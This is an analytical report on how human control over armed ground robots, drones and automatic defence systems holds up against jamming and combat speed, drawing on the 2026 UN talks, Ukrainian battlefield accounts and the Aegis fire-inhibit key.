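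The experts' chair told a later meeting, according to a UN transcript, that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The experts had left open whether the rules should be legally binding.

Whether to negotiate binding rules was the main dispute when the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, where Foundation's robots were on trial,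 was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Early on 21 November, delegates at UN talks agreed on a compromise that gives experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

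The accounts of the outcome mention no inspections, deposited records or other means of verification. Nakamitsu complained in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that disputes over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing even how states were implementing their existing obligations under the convention.

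## Whether a held switch survives jamming and the speed of combat

On a crewed vehicle, the palm switch works through a short cable that an enemy can't easily reach. On a robot, the operator's squeeze usually travels by radio, which an enemy can jam. If the robot's electronics disable the gun whenever the operator's messages stop, jamming has the same effect as letting go of the switch, so an enemy can disarm the robot. If the electronics leave the gun enabled, the operator can't stop it from firing while the signal is jammed.

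Jamming blocks messages but can't create a valid one, so it can't make a gun fire if the gun needs a fresh message for every shot. A weapon that fires unless a supervisor vetoes the shot is more dangerous when its signal is jammed, because the veto never arrives.

### Three responses to a lost link

Designers have to decide in advance what the robot does when it loses contact.

| Response | What the robot does | What jamming achieves | What control the operator keeps |
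|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | Disables the gun almost at once | The robot can't shoot | No shot without a current squeeze |
| Honour an approval | Finishes the approved attack, then disables the gun | It stops new attacks, but not the approved one | The operator chose the target but can't call off the attack |
| Continue alone | Selects and attacks new targets within preset limits | It cuts off the supervisor | Only the limits set beforehand |

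The first response preserves what Bob Stephan promised for ATLAS, but the robot may become useless just when the enemy attacks. Short interruptions can be nearly as bad as long ones if the gun stays disabled for several seconds after each. The robot could still drive back to its own lines with the firing circuit open, so the enemy would stop it from firing but not capture it.

Acting on an approval that can no longer be cancelled adds little risk if the shot follows within a second or two. After a minute, the operator may have seen a civilian walk up to the target but have no way to stop the shot. An expiry time, like the one in Kongsberg's patent, limits this risk. A designer could build the limit into hardware by having the operator's message close a relay that a simple timer opens a few seconds later. Targeting software then couldn't extend the permission, although it could still aim at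 the wrong thing while the relay was closed.

If the robot continues alone, controls that depend on a person's hand no longer work. Under the Pentagon's directive, a robot that chose new targets after losing contact would count as an autonomous weapon. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, suggests judging such weapons by how much damage they could do before a person can next intervene. If nobody can intervene, he writes, the damage is limited by the weapon's range, endurance, sensors and ammunition.

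Enemies also jam satellite navigation. According to *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026), the Ukrainian army set up radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming during Operation Vivaldi, a 2026 offensive near Lyman. Losing GPS doesn't affect a palm switch, but it can defeat a software limit on where a gun may fire.

### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

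Ukraine had bought nearly 15,000 ground robots by 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026). Most carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. War on the Rocks reported that the number of military units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the manufacturer Tencore and so has a commercial interest in the forecast, told MyJoyOnline that he expected demand for around 40,000 in 2026. He expected at least 10 to 15% of them to be armed, which would be at least 4,000 to 6,000 robots.

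The best-known armed robot is the Droid TW-12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says one held a position for 45 days in 2025 with no soldiers beside it. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* dates the mission to late in the year and reports that the robot was serviced and reloaded every 48 hours. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) dates it to the summer and adds that drones overhead sent targeting data to a remote operator. A person therefore fired the gun, which fits The National's (2026) description of the model as remotely operated. The mission would be better evidence about held switches if the corps published how often the link failed and whether the gun went safe each time.

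People also controlled the weapons in a later attack north of Dobropillya. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, reports that operators killed five Russian soldiers there using three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns.

A larger attack near Lyman on 28 October 2026 is much less certain. Russian sources claim that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges, and that Russian drones stopped them. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command as of 6 November. If the Russian account is right, bombs and explosive drones stopped the robots, so the attack provides little evidence about jamming.

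The chief executive of DevDroid, which makes the Droid, told Ukrainska Pravda that the company adds an electric trigger to the machine gun without otherwise modifying it. Software can therefore fire the gun unless a separate contact interrupts the trigger circuit. The software already detects people by their heat or movement and tracks them. A company commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade who goes by Makar described a turret that patrols a sector automatically and alerts the operator when someone approaches, and the operator then decides whether to fire.

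Makar's description of a grenade-launcher turret is harder to interpret. The turret can store 10 to 15 targets, and the operator can mark the edges of a wood. If infantry are moving there, he said, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". He may have meant that the operator orders the fire and the computer spreads the grenades across the wood. If the turret instead starts firing when it detects movement, the operator has approved an area in advance and nobody releases the individual shots. He was describing what the turret can do, not a particular attack.

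The same doubt applies to an air-defence robot that the Third Army Corps unveiled in June. Milwaukee Independent describes it as capable of tracking and engaging aerial targets autonomously, which doesn't establish whether crews let it fire without approval. Outsiders often have to take armies at their word on such questions, as the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out in Dawat Media 24's *What Do Ukraine’s Robot Soldiers Mean for the Future of Warfare?*

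An officer in Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade told MyJoyOnline that the operator makes the final decision because a robot might misidentify someone or attack a civilian. DevDroid was still working on a way for its robots to return if they lost contact. It also wants future models to travel to a place, watch for enemy soldiers, engage them "if necessary" and return, all without an operator. A gun that goes safe when the link drops is compatible with the automatic return but not with these unsupervised missions.

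In October 2026, a Ukrainian supply robot drove itself for 93% of a 20 km route, according to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and an operator took over for 1.4 km. Autonomous driving made the robot less dependent on its satellite link without giving its software control of a weapon.

### What a cable changes

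An operator can avoid radio jamming by controlling the robot through a fibre-optic cable. The cable limits the robot's range, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it (RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026). According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026), cable-controlled flying drones have quickly grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses.

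The operator of an explosive drone on a cable can keep steering it until impact, and can usually turn it away if the target proves to be wrong. On a ground robot, a cable would keep a palm switch working through heavy jamming. But the robot's electronics would still need a rule for a broken cable, which would cut off the switch's signal much as jamming cuts off a radio's.

Mesh networks also make a lost link less likely. Drones, robots and ground stations relay commands to one another, so the operator's message can take a second route if the enemy jams the first. Designers still have to choose what the robot does when every route fails.

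### Drones that finish an attack after losing contact

Flying drones have gone further than ground robots towards the other two responses. Often the operator guides the drone until it is near a target, and software then steers it through the end of the flight, when jamming is likely to be strongest. If the operator picked that target, a person has still authorised the attack but may be unable to stop it.

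Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold that year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The tenfold figure doesn't separate strikes in which a person chose the target from any in which software did.

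An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that the operator guides to the right area and that searches for and identifies a target itself if it loses contact. In that case, the operator has approved the area but not the particular target. The expert thought that operators would remain necessary, partly because a navigation error on a long flight could bring the drone down on friendly troops or civilians.

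The clearest claim that no person chose the victims comes from a drone maker. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports that the maker sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. If the account is accurate, people played no part in the attack after launching the drones. This was a single test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

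Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that the drones can now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. This doesn't in itself mean that software picks the target. However, nobody has to press anything when the drone arrives, and a hold-to-run control would need a reliable link over hundreds of kilometres.

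### How many seconds an operator has

Even with a perfect link, transmission and the operator's response take time. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the target and 0.3 seconds to press the control, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. The total is 2.1 seconds. These assumed times are fairly generous, since they require an alert operator who is already looking at the right part of the screen.

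The operator's distance from the robot adds almost no delay. A DevDroid manager said in The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* that operators can sit 50 km away, and a radio signal covers that distance in less than a thousandth of a second. Compressing the video and relaying it takes much longer.

The drone speeds in the table are top speeds from Kiến Thức's *Nga, Ukraine chạy đua phát triển UAV "cảm tử" phản lực*, a Vietnamese report on Russian drones. The 800-metre distance is the effective range of Bullfrog's machine gun. The vehicle and rocket figures are illustrative.

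| Threat | Distance and speed | Time available | Time left after the operator's 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 propeller drone | 800 m at 185 km/h | 15.6 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Vehicle crossing a gap between buildings | 100 m at 36 km/h | 10 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Geran-5 jet drone | 800 m at 600 km/h | 4.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Anti-tank rocket | 200 m at 200 m/s | 1 second | None |

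The time left has to cover aiming, shooting and the flight of the bullets. For the propeller drone and the vehicle, a held switch is a minor hindrance, and the operator could spend several more seconds looking. The jet drone leaves an unsure operator almost no time to keep looking. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that by August 2026 Russia was making more jet drones than Geran-2s, so this harder case is becoming more common.

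A crew can gain time by detecting the drone earlier. If radar picks up a Geran-5 at 5 km, about 25 seconds pass before it comes within 800 metres. The operator can use that time to identify it and squeeze the palm switch before the gun can usefully fire. The switch is a serious handicap mainly when a threat appears at close range, or when several arrive together and one person has to judge them all. Anna Nadibaidze, who studies international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, told Dawat Media 24 that her concern was whether people get "enough time and space" to exercise judgement, which a switch can't provide.

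### Why vehicle protection systems fire by themselves

The rocket in the table would hit the vehicle more than a second before the operator's command arrived. Putting the operator inside the vehicle removes the link delay, but recognising the rocket and pressing a control would still take 1.8 seconds. Even pressing at the first flash, without judging anything, would take a fifth of a second. The system would then still have to launch an interceptor to meet the rocket at a safe distance.

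The Army has therefore accepted automatic fire from Trophy on its M1 tanks and, as Breaking Defense reported, from a similar system called Iron Fist on its Bradley fighting vehicles. Their task is also easier for software than ATLAS's, because few harmless objects fly at a tank as fast as a rocket. The main danger is probably to soldiers standing nearby when the system fires.

A person can still control when such a system is able to fire. For example, a crew could use a switch in the power supply to turn it off while infantry walk beside the vehicle, and turn it back on when the infantry move away. Cutting the power would prevent firing whatever the software did. The system could still fire automatically while the switch was on, whereas a palm switch and trigger together require a person to act for each burst.

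### One approval for five targets

In 2019, Bruce Jette considered extending automatic fire to ground vehicles, which usually have people in them. Under his proposal, one person would approve a list of five targets, and the gun would fire only on those. He told Breaking Defense that an officer might use live video from a drone to clear a platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets. Jette accepted that the person giving approval might never see the targets directly, but he wanted the screen to show an actual image or something close to it, rather than just a dot.

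Jette's reason was speed. He said the turret would be "as fast as a fly", because a fly's brain processes what it sees at about 80 hertz and a human's at about 60. The comparison doesn't explain much, because a cycle at 60 hertz is only about four thousandths of a second longer than one at 80, and a person takes hundreds of times that difference to recognise a target.

Group approval saves only a modest amount of time if the person looks at each target properly. With the assumed times above, five separate approvals take 10.5 seconds. Looking at each target for 1.5 seconds and then approving all five together takes 8.1 seconds, which is 2.4 seconds less. To save much more, the person would have to spend less time on each target or approve the list before the fight begins. Approving early also helps against jamming, because the robot needs no further message, but it gives the situation more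 time to change. If the gun takes four seconds per target, the fifth engagement starts 16 seconds after the first, and someone on foot can walk about 22 metres in that time.

Jette's plan needs an automated trigger, but the officer could still hold a palm switch throughout the sequence and let go to stop it, provided the link worked. The switch couldn't confine the gun to the five approved targets, since only software can tell one truck from another. A mechanical counter could block the gun after a set number of rounds. This would limit the damage but wouldn't control where the rounds went.

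Stuart Russell objected that under group approval "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions", and he thought fully autonomous tanks were only a short step away. He is right that the algorithm decides when to fire, and that it alone recognizes the targets if the officer merely accepts the list. But an officer who examines five clear images and strikes out two has made a real decision about the targets.

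Such weapons also have precedents. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes older munitions that release several smaller ones over a group of targets chosen by a person, and each of these then selects its own target. This weakens the idea that group approval would be a new step, but it doesn't address Russell's worry about where the next step leads, because a robot can stay in the area and keep shooting long after such a munition would have landed.

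Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, called Jette's project "the logical first step" in learning what such weapons can and can't do. He wanted the Army to collect data, find out how prone the algorithms are to error and only then debate which tasks to give them. He supported building and testing the turret, but that leaves open whether one person should approve five targets at once. Russell and Work disagree mostly about whether an army that has built and tested an automated trigger will be willing to leave it unused.

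### The key on an Aegis warship

The US Navy has long combined automatic fire with a physical switch that can prevent it. Aegis, the system that links a warship's radar to its weapons, has an Auto-Special mode like the one in the Pentagon's safety guide, and the captain approves the rules under which the computer fires. Scharre describes a separate Fire Inhibit Switch, which is operated with a key. When the key is turned to red or is missing, the weapons have no power to launch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that with the switch off "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". Turning the key to green makes the weapons live.

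Scharre watched Galluch's sailors use the key in a simulator. In manual mode, they identified a threat and launched a missile in under a minute. With part of the work automated, they took less than half as long. They then switched on the automatic mode, Auto-Special, while the key was still red, and nothing happened when a target appeared. An officer turned the key to green, the computer fired within a few seconds, and the officer turned the key back to red. In a final run, the computer launched a missile and the crew destroyed it in flight.

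While the key is green, the computer may fire automatically once, many times or not at all. In the demonstration, the key was green for seconds, with an officer's hand on it. Galluch said that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that a crew of ten or twelve can miss things when missiles arrive from several directions. In such an attack, the key might stay green for much longer. Unlike a palm switch, a turned key presumably stays where it is if the officer collapses.

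Crews also use the key for testing. When a ship reaches a new area, they run the automatic rules with the key on red to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger a launch. A software error then produces a warning rather than a launch. An army could test a robot's targeting software the same way, with the firing circuit open.

The key does not stop a crew from firing at the wrong target by mistake. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter, and the captain ordered the ship to fire, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. Scharre thinks that well-written automatic rules should have prevented the shot, because the airliner was on a commercial route and transmitting its identity.

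An Aegis officer turns the key on the same ship as the weapons, so an enemy can't jam it. A robot's operator would have to send the key's position by radio, which brings back the choice between a gun that jamming disarms and one that the operator can't stop. Soldiers could instead turn a key on the robot before it leaves and fit a clockwork or electronic timer, separate from the targeting computer, that opens the firing circuit after 30 minutes. If civilian vehicles enter the area once every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving during those 30 minutes is about 5%. Jamming wouldn't disarm the robot before the timer ran out, but the operator might not be able to disarm it either.
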